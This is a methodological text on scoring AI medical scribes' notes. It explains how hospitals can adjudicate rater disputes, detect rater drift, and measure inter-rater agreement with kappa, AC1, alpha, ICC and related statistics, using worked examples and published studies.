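It is better to give the adjudicator both raters' entries with the names removed. The adjudicator checks the source, writes down the decision and cites the rule behind it. If no rule covers the case, the decision becomes a new example in the manual. The organiser should also count how often the adjudicator agrees with each rater. Fox and colleagues did this for their AI panel because the model that settled disagreements came from the same company as one of the two reviewers. It agreed with the other company's model 531 times out of 812, so it did not simply favour the model from its own company.

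When only one rater reports an error, the other may have judged it acceptable or missed it. The organiser should ask that rater which happened and record the answer separately from the original score.

AHDI wants transcriptionists to know in advance how to challenge a score, and some organisations appoint a final authority for disputes that are hard to resolve. With an AI scribe, the company that makes it or the doctor who held the consultation could challenge the score. A doctor might point out, for example, that the dose changed after the recording stopped. Whoever challenges a deduction should cite the source and the rule, and someone who did not score the note should review the challenge.

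Companies have an incentive to challenge unfair deductions but not to report errors that raters missed. If only companies challenge scores, corrections will therefore mostly raise scores. A hospital can balance this by having a second rater check a random sample of notes that lost no points. When a challenge changes how a rule applies, the hospital should correct the scores of every affected product, including those whose makers didn't complain.

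### Why agreement comes before discussion

The hospital should calculate agreement between raters from the scores they gave before any discussion. Suppose two raters score 50 notes and reach the same pass-or-fail decision on 35, then discuss the other 15 and agree on every one. Agreement was 70% before the discussion and 100% after it, but any two people who talk until they agree will reach 100%. If one of the original raters later scores notes alone, the 70% is a much better guide to how much the result depends on who did the scoring.

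Chen and colleagues report the final grades but no figure for agreement before the senior doctor stepped in, so readers can't tell whether the practice round worked well. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports the initial agreement as well as the final results. The study tested whether two scribes carried 20 interpreter errors into their notes, which required 40 judgements. The coders agreed on 39 and settled the other by consensus.

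That agreement is high partly because the question was narrow. The coders looked for the effect of a known mistake, whereas raters using a scoring manual have to find the errors first. High agreement on narrow questions is a good reason to break a rater's task into smaller decisions, but it is weak evidence of how well the same people would agree when searching a whole document for errors.

The form should lock each rater's entry before the other rater or the adjudicator sees it, and store the final decision in a separate field. If raters correct their own entries in a spreadsheet after a meeting, they erase the record of where they originally disagreed. The agreement calculation should exclude scores from the practice rounds, because the raters were still learning the rules.

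### Checking for drift

Raters can change their standards gradually without noticing. After seeing the same small fault in a hundred notes, they may stop recording it. The scribe can also change during this time. Fox and colleagues warn that these products update continuously, and they could not get a version number for any of the three scribes in their census. If the number of recorded errors falls, the hospital needs to know whether the scribe improved or the raters became more lenient.

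One way to check whether raters' scoring has changed is to have them rescore a fixed set of old notes from time to time, mixed in with new ones. Suppose raters found 30 errors in this set in January and find only 24 in July. The notes haven't changed, so the 20% fall comes from the raters. If recorded errors in new notes also fell by 20% over the same period, that fall is no evidence that the scribe got better. The set has to be large enough, and the gap between scorings long enough, that raters don't remember the answers. Notes with unusual stories are a poor choice because raters recognise them.

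AHDI recommends reviewing transcriptionists' work at least every quarter, and more often for anyone who falls short of the standard. A hospital could check its raters on the same schedule, with extra checks after a new rater joins or a product changes. It should check each rater separately, because the average can stay the same if one rater becomes stricter and another more lenient.

Sometimes the standard changes because someone has revised the manual. An early version of the AI panel in the census upheld 37.3% of the candidates from a pilot set of 121 notes, while the final version upheld 10.5% in the full census. The models, the search and the notes all changed between the two, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the fall. A hospital can avoid this problem by scoring one batch of notes under both the old and the new manual before it switches. It should also record the manual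 version with every score, so that later readers don't mistake the effect of a new rule for an improvement in the scribe's safety.

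## Statistics for measuring agreement between raters

Suppose Rater A and Rater B score the furosemide note separately and both give it 97. Rater A deducts three points for the halved dose. Rater B misses the dose error and deducts one point for each of three misspelled names. Their scores match, but they found none of the same errors. If a doctor corrected only the errors Rater B found, the patient would still be on half her dose.

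The same problem arises in scoring translations. *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework* (Mariana, Cox and Melby, 2015) describes a test in which two certified translators marked the errors in one student translation. Their markings produced scores of 66.9% and 58.3%. The paper calls these scores very similar, but notes that the translators had not necessarily marked the same types of error.

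A hospital therefore has to measure agreement at each level where raters can differ, from the individual error up to the total.

| Level | How two raters might differ over the furosemide note |
|---|---|
| Whether there is an error | A records a wrong dose and B records nothing |
| Where the error is | A marks "20 mg" and B marks the whole plan |
| Its class | A records a wrong output and B records an omission of the right dose |
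| Its severity grade | A grades it critical and B grades it moderate |
| The total score | A gives 97 and B gives 99 |

*Constructing a semantic predication gold standard from the biomedical literature* applies this approach to a different task, in which people mark relationships between medical concepts in research papers. It reports agreement separately for two subtasks, finding the right words and assigning them to a category.

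Raters can only agree or disagree about the class and severity of an error that both have recorded. If two raters record only one error in common and grade it the same way, their agreement on severity is 100%, but it is based on a single case, so a report should always give the number of errors that both raters recorded. To get enough shared errors, organisers can give both raters the same list of errors to grade.

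### Severity grades

In their companion paper on omissions, Fox and colleagues had one of their co-authors, a physician, grade the severity of 20 facts using written definitions, without seeing the grades two AI models had already given. Where the models differed, the researchers used the lower grade.

| AI models' grade | Physician: critical | Physician: supporting | Physician: peripheral | Total |
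|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Supporting | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Peripheral | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 5 | 20 |

The grades match for 3 + 6 + 5 = 14 facts, so exact agreement is 70%. Some of those matches would have happened by chance. The models called 7 of the 20 facts critical and the physician called 4 critical. If both had given out their grades at random, they would have agreed on "critical" for 7/20 × 4/20 = 7% of the facts. Doing the same for the other two grades and adding up gives the total agreement expected by chance:

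(7 × 4 + 7 × 11 + 6 × 5) ÷ (20 × 20) = 135 ÷ 400 = 0.3375

Cohen's kappa, the best-known agreement statistic for two raters, subtracts this from the observed agreement and divides by the most the raters could have gained over chance:

Kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.3375) ÷ (1 − 0.3375) = 0.55

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The formula treats the physician's and the models' grades alike, so it can't show which were more accurate.

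Plain kappa treats every mismatch as total disagreement, although confusing critical with supporting is a smaller error than confusing critical with peripheral. All six mismatches in the table are one grade apart. The physician said of one fact that it "could really be supporting or peripheral", which is a good reason to give partial credit for near matches.

Weighted kappa gives that credit. With linear weights on a three-grade scale, a mismatch of one grade earns half a point and a mismatch of two grades earns nothing. Observed agreement becomes (14 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.85. Agreement expected by chance rises too, because random grades would often land one step apart:

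(7 × 11 + 7 × 4 + 7 × 5 + 6 × 11) ÷ 400 = 206 ÷ 400 = 0.515

Half of that is 0.2575, and adding it to the 0.3375 for exact matches gives 0.595. Weighted kappa is then (0.85 − 0.595) ÷ (1 − 0.595) = 0.63.

The result depends on how much credit raters get for choosing adjacent grades. Quadratic weights, another common choice, give them three quarters of full credit. A scoring manual could also base the credit on the difference in points deducted. If AHDI's deductions of 3, 1 and 0.25 applied to these three grades, confusing critical with supporting would change the score by 2 points, and confusing supporting with peripheral would change it by 0.75.

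| Credit for a mismatch of one grade | Kappa |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Half | 0.63 |
| Three quarters | 0.73 |
| Based on the difference in AHDI's points | 0.52 |

The last figure is the lowest because five of the six mismatches are between critical and supporting, the distinction that affects the score most. That figure is probably the most relevant for a manual that deducts points. Whatever the weights, the manual should specify them before anyone sees the results.

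Researchers often describe kappa values with labels that Landis and Koch proposed. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary. The labels can mean very little, since for the 20 facts, giving half a point for a near miss is enough to change agreement from moderate to substantial.

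The table of counts is more informative than any of these figures. The physician graded four facts "critical" and the models graded seven. With those totals, the two sides could have matched on at most 4 critical, 7 supporting and 5 peripheral facts, or 16 of the 20. The different totals therefore made at least four of the six mismatches unavoidable. The first thing to discuss after such a result is how serious an error has to be to count as critical.

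### When errors are rare

The 20 facts were fairly evenly spread across the grades. Errors in a medical document are not, because most sentences contain none. Suppose two raters check 100 sentences:

| | Rater B flags it | Rater B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A flags it** | 1 | 2 |
| **Rater A does not** | 3 | 94 |

They agree on 1 + 94 = 95 sentences. But A flagged three sentences and B flagged four, and raters who flagged that many at random would agree almost as often:

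0.03 × 0.04 + 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.9324

Kappa is (0.95 − 0.9324) ÷ (1 − 0.9324) = 0.26. When errors are rare, chance agreement is already close to 100%, so five disagreements remove most of the possible improvement over chance. If the same raters had flagged about half the sentences (48 together, 2 by A alone, 3 by B alone and 47 by neither), agreement would still be 95% but kappa would be 0.90.

This can produce odd-looking results. Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model*, report a kappa of only 0.61 for three physicians who agreed unanimously on 245 of 250 AI answers. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call this a paradox that biases kappa and point to the advantages of Gwet's AC1 as an alternative.

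AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of sentences that the raters flagged. This is at most 0.5 and becomes very small when errors are rare. Here p is 3.5%, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.035 × 0.965 = 0.068, and AC1 is (0.95 − 0.068) ÷ (1 − 0.068) = 0.95.

The raters shared only one of the six sentences that either of them flagged, so an AC1 of 0.95 greatly overstates how well they find errors. It mainly reflects the 94 sentences that both left alone. If they had shared none, with A flagging three sentences and B flagging four different ones, AC1 would still be 0.92, while kappa would fall to −0.04. For judging how well raters find errors, kappa's low value is fair and needs no correction.

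AC1 does have reasonable uses. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, report it for yes-or-no ratings in which some features were present in at least 85% of the cases. Agreement that a feature is nearly always present can be a real achievement. But an AC1 from one study is not comparable with a kappa from another. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports an AC1 of 0.757 and a kappa of 0.565 for the same pair of raters.

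A simpler statistic, positive agreement, leaves out the sentences that neither rater flagged:

Positive agreement = 2 × errors found by both ÷ (errors found by A + errors found by B) = 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 4) = 2/7, or 29%

The raters made seven flags in total, and two of those were on the sentence they both flagged, so positive agreement is 29%. Adding more clean text to the document does not change this figure. With 994 unflagged sentences instead of 94, overall agreement would rise to 99.5% and AC1 to 0.995, but positive agreement would still be 29%. A manual should report positive agreement with the three counts behind it: one error found by both raters, two by A alone and three by B alone.

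### Where the error is

Kappa needs a fixed number of items, such as 100 sentences. A list of required facts also works, because every rater answers yes or no to each fact. But a rater searching freely for fabrications can mark a word, a phrase or half a page, and there is no natural count of places where they marked nothing.

Researchers who annotate medical texts usually deal with this by treating one person's marks as correct and scoring the other's against them with the F-measure. The F-measure combines the share of correct marks that the second person found with the share of the second person's marks that were correct. *Dementia-related volumetric assessments in neuroradiology reports* used this method for two radiology registrars because most words in the reports had no label. The result is the same whichever person's marks are treated as correct. In the 100-sentence example, B flagged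 four sentences, including one of the three that A flagged, so the F-measure is 2 × (1/3 × 1/4) ÷ (1/3 + 1/4) = 2/7, the same as positive agreement.

An agreement score depends on what counts as a match. In *Using text mining techniques to extract phenotypic information from the PhenoCHF corpus*, two annotators marked signs and symptoms of heart failure in discharge summaries. Their F-measure was 0.69 when the marked words had to be identical and 0.97 when they only had to overlap. In one case, one annotator marked "significant left atrial dilation" and the other left out "significant".

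Differences in how much text raters mark for the same error rarely matter for a deduction score. A workable rule is to treat two entries as the same error if a single correction would fix both. Under this rule, "20 mg" and "furosemide 20 mg every morning" match, but two separate wrong doses in one medication section do not. Omitted facts can't be marked in the draft, so raters should match omissions by the source passage where the missing fact appears.

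### Several raters and missing ratings

Hospitals often have more than two raters, and some will miss a session. Krippendorff's alpha can handle both. It compares disagreement instead of agreement:

Alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

Here three raters have decided which of six errors are critical, but each rater skipped at least one:

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
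| Error 1 | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Error 2 | Critical | Critical | Not critical |
| Error 3 | Not critical | Not critical | – |
| Error 4 | Critical | Not critical | – |
| Error 5 | Not critical | Not critical | Not critical |
| Error 6 | – | – | Critical |

Alpha excludes error 6 because only one person rated it, which leaves 13 ratings. For each rating, alpha uses the share of the other ratings of the same error that differ from it. For error 2, each of the two "critical" ratings differs from one of the other two ratings (0.5), and the "not critical" rating differs from both (1), for a total of 2. The two ratings of error 4 differ from each other, which adds another 2. Observed disagreement is the average of these shares across all 13 ratings, 4 ÷ 13 = 0.31.

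Expected disagreement is the chance that two ratings drawn at random from all 13 would differ. Six ratings are "critical" and seven are not, so the chance is (2 × 6 × 7) ÷ (13 × 12) = 0.54. Alpha is 1 − (0.31 ÷ 0.54) = 0.43.

Fleiss' kappa also works for several raters, but it has to discard any item that someone skipped. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) compared kappa and alpha in computer simulations. The two were almost identical when no ratings were missing. With half the ratings deleted at random, alpha stayed close to the true value, while kappa was off by more than 20%. But raters may skip notes for a reason, and alpha can't correct for that if, for example, C left out the longest and most difficult ones.

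Alpha also works for ordered grades and numbers, and it treats larger differences as more disagreement. It does not solve the problem of rare errors. In the 100-sentence example, alpha is 0.26, the same as kappa.

### Agreement on the total score

For total scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between documents. In this invented example, three raters have each scored the same four notes:

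| | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 100 | 99 | 97 | 94 | 97.5 |
| Rater B | 99 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 97.25 |
| Rater C | 98 | 97 | 95 | 92 | 95.5 |
| Average | 99 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 96.75 |

The scores vary partly because Note 1 is better than Note 4 and partly because Rater C is stricter than Rater A. They also vary because Rater B is one point stricter than Rater A on the first three notes but two points more lenient on Note 4. A critical error that Rater B missed in Note 4 would explain this three-point shift.

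A two-way analysis of variance, which any statistics package can run, separates these sources. It gives a mean square (a measure of variation) of 14.75 for the notes, 4.75 for the raters and 0.75 for everything else, called the residual. Three subtractions and divisions turn these into variance components:

- Notes: (14.75 − 0.75) ÷ 3 raters = 4.67
- Raters: (4.75 − 0.75) ÷ 4 notes = 1.00
- Residual: 0.75

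Several versions of the ICC are possible, and the same 12 scores give quite different results:

| | One rater | Average of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | 4.67 ÷ (4.67 + 1.00 + 0.75) = 0.73 | 4.67 ÷ (4.67 + 1.75 ÷ 3) = 0.89 |
| Consistency | 4.67 ÷ (4.67 + 0.75) = 0.86 | 4.67 ÷ (4.67 + 0.75 ÷ 3) = 0.95 |

Consistency measures whether raters put the notes in the same order with the same gaps, regardless of how strict each rater is overall. If A and C were the only raters, their consistency would be perfect, because C is always exactly two points lower. But with a pass mark of 98, A passes Note 2 and C fails it. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction, noting that consistency is enough for picking the highest and lowest in a group, while selecting by a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement. A manual with a pass mark should therefore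 report absolute agreement.

It should also report the ICC for a single rater if only one will score each note in routine use. Averaging cancels out some of each rater's quirks, so the ICC for an average is almost always higher. In Haider and colleagues' study, the physicians' marks for completeness had an ICC of 0.64 for one rater and 0.84 for the average of three. A hospital that quoted the higher figure but had only one clinician score each note would overstate the reliability of its scores.

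Averaging can also let a note with one dangerous error pass. If two raters find a wrong dose and give 97 while a third misses it and gives 100, the average is 98 and the note passes.

According to Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a report should also state whether every rater scored every document and whether the raters represent a larger group. If some raters did not score every document, the analysis may need a one-way model, which can't separate a rater's strictness from other variation. *Interrater reliability in the assessment of physiotherapy students* used this model because six teachers could not all assess every student, and reports that it usually gives a lower ICC than the consistency version. A hospital normally wants to know how its other clinicians would score, so it should treat its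 raters as a random sample.

### Scores close to the maximum

The ICC can be low even when raters hardly ever disagree. If every note is excellent, there is little variation between notes to detect, and small differences between raters make up most of what remains. Here two raters mark the accuracy of five notes from 1 to 5:

| | Rater A's marks | Rater B's marks | ICC | Average rwg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
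| Mostly excellent notes | 5, 5, 4, 5, 5 | 5, 4, 5, 5, 5 | −0.33 | 0.90 |
| Notes of varied quality | 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

In both rows, the raters give the same score to three notes and differ by one mark on two. Only the spread of scores across the notes changes, and the ICC rises from below zero to 0.92.

The last column shows the within-group agreement index, rwg, which looks at one document at a time. It compares the variance of the raters' marks with the variance they would have if every rater chose a mark at random:

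rwg = 1 − variance of the raters' marks ÷ variance of random marks

On a scale with A equally likely marks, the random variance is (A² − 1) ÷ 12, which is 2 for a five-point scale. If two raters give 4 and 5, the variance of their marks is 0.5, so rwg is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. If both give 5, rwg is 1.

A ceiling tends to raise rwg because it leaves the raters less room to differ. On an average note, a strict rater might give 2 and a lenient one 4, for an rwg of 0. On an excellent note, the lenient rater can't go above 5 and the strict one might give 4, so rwg rises to 0.75 although neither rater has become stricter or more lenient. Rwg would also be 1 if all the raters gave every note a 5 without reading it.

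The value of rwg also depends on the range assumed for random scores. The three scores for Note 4 (94, 96 and 92) have a variance of 4. If random scores could fall anywhere from 0 to 100, their variance would be 850 and rwg would be 0.995. If they could fall only from 90 to 100, their variance would be 10 and rwg would be 0.60. The full range is unrealistic because nobody expects an AI scribe's note to score as low as 12. rwg is therefore a poor choice for deduction scores unless the manual sets a realistic range in advance. It suits the short rating scale that some manuals use alongside deductions.

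The ICC can be low even when average scores are not high. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, had two AI raters score four AI models' answers to clinical cases. For one model, which both raters gave at least 85% of the available points, the ICC was −0.12. The researchers attribute this to a ceiling effect, in which scores cluster near the maximum. But the ICC was even lower, −0.15, for a model that received only 56% of the points from one rater and 63% from the other. Anyone who attributes a low ICC to a ceiling effect should therefore show the spread of the scores and the size of the differences between the raters.

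### The difference in points

The typical difference in points between raters shows how far a note's score might move if someone else rated it, which a hospital can't learn from an ICC of 0.73. In the example, the average difference is 1.67 points across the three pairs of raters and four notes. The variance components give a similar result. For any two raters drawn from the same pool, the standard deviation of their difference is √(2 × (1.00 + 0.75)) = 1.9 points. Differences of this size are large when the pass mark is only two points below the maximum.

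The direction of the differences matters as well as their size. A is exactly two points above C on every note, so A and C could resolve their difference by agreeing on how strict to be. B is one point above C on three notes and four points above on the other. The average difference between B and C is slightly smaller, at 1.75 points, but B has probably missed something dangerous in that last note.

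A Bland–Altman plot shows such patterns by plotting the difference between two raters' scores for each document against the average of the two scores. Geijer and colleagues recommend it over an ordinary scatter plot and over correlation. To show why, they altered one of their own datasets so that one rater scored too high on low values and too low on high ones. The correlation was still 0.94, and the problem was visible in the Bland–Altman plot but not in the scatter plot. They advise using the plot only to describe the data, partly because of doubts about the assumptions behind its limits of agreement.

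Deduction scores can also change by several points at once. If two raters match on 19 notes and differ by three points on the twentieth, their average difference is only 0.15. A report should therefore also give the share of notes on which raters differ by at least the deduction for a critical error, and the share on which they disagree about whether the note passes.

### A harsh rater or a bad document

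When every rater scores every note, it is easy to see that C is strict and that Note 4 is poor. If the hospital had saved time by giving Notes 1 and 2 only to C and Notes 3 and 4 only to A, C's average would have been 97.5 and A's 95.5. C would have looked more lenient, although C scores every note two points lower than A.

If raters' workloads overlap, a statistical model can correct for differences in their strictness. Mariana and colleagues tested one on nine novice raters who scored translations by their errors. They gave most translations to two raters and avoided pairing the same two raters twice. All nine also scored one shared translation, called the anchor. These overlaps link all the raters, so the model can estimate each rater's strictness even if they mostly scored different texts.

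The model they used, many-facet Rasch measurement, puts documents and raters on one scale. For each pair of neighbouring marks, such as 7 and 8 out of 9, it estimates:

Log of the odds of the higher mark = quality of the document − severity of the rater − difficulty of reaching that mark

The odds of a high mark fall when the rater is severe or the document is poor, and each effect applies regardless of the other. The software uses estimates of rater severity and document quality to calculate a "fair average", the score expected after adjusting for who did the rating.

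The raters' actual averages ranged from 4.00 to 8.00 out of 9, so a translation's score could depend heavily on who happened to rate it. Two raters had the same actual average, 6.29, but their fair averages were 6.13 and 6.76. One was stricter than the other, but their actual averages did not show this because they had scored different translations.

Mariana and colleagues report a rater separation reliability of 0.97, which means that the raters differed reliably in strictness and so were not interchangeable. A high value is easy to misread as excellent agreement. They also checked whether each rater applied their own standard consistently. One of the nine was too erratic to fall within the ideal range, though not by enough to spoil the results.

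Adjusted scores are useful for comparing products scored by different raters, but they have a serious limitation for safety because the adjustment takes the average rater as the standard. If C's scores are low because C finds errors that A and B overlook, the adjustment will count this as rater severity and raise C's scores. Before adjusting any scores, a hospital should have someone check C's extra deductions against the source.

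### How certain the figure is

A weighted kappa of 0.63 from 20 facts is only a rough estimate. Fox and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.86, which runs from "fair" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. The physician matched the grade for seven of the eight facts on which the two AI models had disagreed, but for only seven of the 12 on which they had agreed. One would expect a higher match rate where the models had agreed, but the sample is small, and a statistical test suggests that the difference could easily be due to chance.

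The interval came from bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the original items, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each time an item is drawn, all its ratings must be included. Zapf and colleagues found that intervals made this way were close to accurate, especially with 200 items. When they used a bootstrap method that separated an item's ratings, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

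If a consultation was noisy, raters may disagree about many errors in all the notes that different scribes wrote from it. Fox and colleagues therefore resampled whole consultations for many of their results, keeping all the data from each one together.

Ignoring the correlation between errors from the same consultation can make a study look far more precise than it is. Suppose 200 errors come from 20 consultations, ten from each, and the raters' disagreements within a consultation have a correlation of 0.2. A standard formula gives a variance 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as for independent errors. The 200 errors then provide about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the correct confidence interval is about 1.7 times as wide as one that assumes independence.

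### Planning an agreement study

In the simplest design, every rater scores every document. Oren and colleagues had two clinicians practise on six case descriptions, then each rate the same 330 new ones without knowing how the researchers had produced them. In Kara and Işık (2026), *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three neurosurgeons each rated all 90 AI answers. If that is too much work, each rater should score a subset that overlaps with the others' and includes a few anchor notes that everyone scores. The raters should resemble the people who will use the manual, since Geijer and colleagues point out that a panel of experts only may not represent ordinary raters.

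Geijer and colleagues cite a suggestion that an ICC needs at least 30 varied items and three raters. Kappa may need more items. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* calculated that it needed 59 scans for a 90% chance of showing that kappa was above 0.50. These are minimums for fairly balanced ratings. If one note in 20 contains a critical error, a random sample of 60 will include about three such notes, far too few to measure agreement on critical errors.

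A hospital can measure agreement between raters with two samples. A random sample of perhaps 60 notes shows how much scores differ in ordinary work. At 20 minutes per note, scoring it would take three raters a total of 60 hours. A second sample, chosen to contain many suspected critical errors, shows whether raters find these errors and grade them alike.

The hospital should report the two sets separately, because the mix of documents affects the statistics. A set that ranges from perfect to very poor raises the ICC, as the five-note example showed. Selection can change kappa too. Fox and colleagues had the same physician grade another 24 facts, deliberately including many that the AI had called critical, and got a weighted kappa of 0.28. They warn against comparing this with the earlier 0.63. The mix of grades may not fully explain the drop, since exact agreement also fell, from 70% to 38%.

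### Which statistic to use

Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more measures, which should point in the same direction. For a scoring manual, the following combinations cover each level:

| What the raters decide | Main statistic | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each required fact is present | Kappa for two raters, alpha for more | Positive agreement on the missing facts |
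| Whether the draft contains other errors | Positive agreement | Errors found by both raters and by each one alone |
| Where an error is | F-measure | The rule for what counts as a match |
| The class of a shared error | Kappa or alpha, without weights | The number of shared errors |
| The severity grade of a shared error | Weighted kappa or alpha | The weights and the full table of grades |
| The total score | ICC for one rater, absolute agreement | The typical difference in points |
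| Pass or fail | Kappa or alpha | Positive agreement on the failed notes |
| A mark from 1 to 5 for one document | rwg | The spread of marks across documents |

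## How far clinicians agree in practice

Published figures for agreement between raters on the quality of a medical document range from 0.07 to 0.95. This range is little help in choosing an instrument because the studies used different statistics on very different documents. Some of the highest figures apply to scores averaged across many raters, while a hospital will often have only one or two.

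### Rating scales

High agreement between raters in one department does not guarantee it in another. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) reports that the original study of PDQI-9, the nine-item scale from 2012, found high reliability between raters. In 2017, before AI scribes, Walker and colleagues tried the scale on 220 emergency department notes, some of them written by human scribes, and collected two ratings of each. Fox and colleagues report that the correlation between the two ratings was 0.07, which means that one rating explains about 0.5% of the variation in the other, and that the scores depended more on the rater than on the note.

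Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, got much higher figures from a modified PDQI-9, though with a different statistic. For each of 97 visits in five specialties, a specialist and Suki's AI scribe each wrote a note from the same recording, and two clinicians scored each note without knowing who had written it. Most of the researchers worked for Suki. The average rwg, which compares the spread of the raters' marks with that of random marks, was 0.88 in orthopaedics, 0.86 in obstetrics and gynaecology, 0.83 in general medicine, 0.76 in paediatrics and 0.68 in cardiology. Palm and colleagues call anything above 0.7 high.

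These figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the average marks were around 4 out of 5 or higher. If two raters ignored the notes and each tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5, they would match half the time and differ by one mark the other half. Their average rwg would be 0.875, which is higher than the figure for four of the five specialties.

The lowest agreement on any item was 0.48, for how well organised the cardiology notes were. One of the two cardiology raters was a "hard grader" whose scores were consistently lower than the other's. This had little effect on the comparison between the scribe and the specialist, since both raters scored both notes, but it would matter a great deal if notes had to reach a pass mark.

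The item closest to a deduction scheme was a yes-or-no question about hallucinations, which had an rwg of 0.94. The raters could have disagreed on 3% to 24% of notes, depending on how the researchers calculated random variance for a two-answer question. The researchers reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the specialists', so 24% would be serious disagreement.

### One rater or the average of five

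PDSQI-9 adapts the older scale to AI-written summaries. It drops the items that rate whether a document is up to date and consistent, and adds items on citations and stigmatising language. In the 2025 test, seven physicians made 779 evaluations of AI-written summaries, and each summary was based on three to five of a patient's earlier notes. The physicians first attended a live training session built around three cases that senior colleagues had scored, then scored three practice cases on their own.

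The test produced an ICC of 0.867, which the paper describes as strong, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575, which it describes as moderate. Cronbach's alpha was 0.879, but despite the similar name, it measures whether the items on the form rise and fall together, so it isn't evidence that the physicians agreed.

Most of the gap between the ICC and Krippendorff's alpha comes from averaging. The published ICC describes the average of several raters' marks, and a simple formula converts it to the figure for one rater:

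ICC for one rater = average ICC ÷ (k − (k − 1) × average ICC)

Here k is the number of raters. With five, an average ICC of 0.867 becomes 0.867 ÷ (5 − 4 × 0.867) = 0.57, almost the same as alpha. The individual items show the same pattern:

| Item | Published ICC, average of five | ICC for one rater | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.947 | 0.78 | 0.765 |
| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.67 | 0.663 |
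| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.43 | 0.421 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.43 | 0.394 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.146 |

Differences in strictness between physicians lower alpha but not this version of the ICC. The last two columns nearly match, so the physicians were probably about equally strict, perhaps because of the training.

Agreement on accuracy was only 0.39 even after that training. One reason is that at least half of the accuracy marks were 5, which left little variation between summaries. The researchers had also told the models to make deliberate errors in many of the summaries, which widened the range of quality and probably raised the agreement figure for the scale as a whole. A hospital testing one good product should expect less agreement than that overall figure.

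### Agreement on the ranking, and shared mistakes

*Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* (Camathias, Papp and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 summaries by a surgeon with 20 by ChatGPT, all describing first visits by children and teenagers with knee problems. Three trained orthopaedic specialists listened to each recording, then marked both summaries from 1 to 6 without knowing who had written them. Agreement between the specialists, measured by the ICC, was 0.64 for overall impression (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.74) and ranged from 0.42 to 0.71 for individual items.

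The lowest figure, 0.42, was for the record of previous treatment. Marks for this item averaged about 3 and varied more than those for any other item, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the low figure. The specialists may have understood the item differently, for example when a child had no previous treatment.

All three specialists preferred the surgeon's summaries on average, by 0.65, 0.58 and 0.87 marks. Camathias and colleagues argue that this shared preference makes their main finding more robust, which is reasonable for a comparison of two authors. This agreement is much weaker evidence about any single summary, because three raters can agree on which author is better while disagreeing about which of that author's summaries are unsafe.

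The main problem in Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, is wide intervals. Fifteen cardiac surgeons marked the same ten summaries of hospital stays for bypass surgery, knowing that AI had written them. The ICC for global quality was 0.62, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.88. This ICC applies to the average mark of all 15 surgeons. The equivalent for one surgeon is only 0.10, which means that about a tenth of the variation in single marks came from real differences between summaries.

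Correctness had the highest ICC, 0.77, or 0.18 for a single surgeon's marks. But many of the low marks for correctness seem to have been mistaken. The surgeons gave 35 marks of 1 or 2, 26 of them in cases where they suspected the summary had miscounted the days since the operation. Gao and colleagues checked the patients' records and found no such errors in the ten summaries, but they did find them in four of the ten physicians' notes that the surgeons had read alongside the summaries.

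The surgeons may have trusted the notes and marked down the summaries for contradicting them. If several surgeons did this for the same few summaries, their shared mistake would have raised the ICC. High agreement can therefore result from a faulty source as well as from good judgement, and raters need the recording or the full patient record to avoid such mistakes.

### Checklists

A checklist replaces a broad question such as "Is this accurate?" with many narrow ones. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026) describes a test in Flanders in which 31 clinicians, nearly all hospital specialists or GPs, checked AI-written summaries of 30 discharge letters. For each summary they answered 61 questions about layout, such as whether a section was present, and 33 about content, such as whether the admission date was correct.

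On a typical layout question, 30 of the 31 clinicians gave the same answer, and on a typical content question, 26 did. With a split of 26 to 5, two randomly chosen clinicians would agree only 72% of the time. In the medication section, where the typical majority was 21 or 22, two randomly chosen clinicians would agree about 56% of the time.

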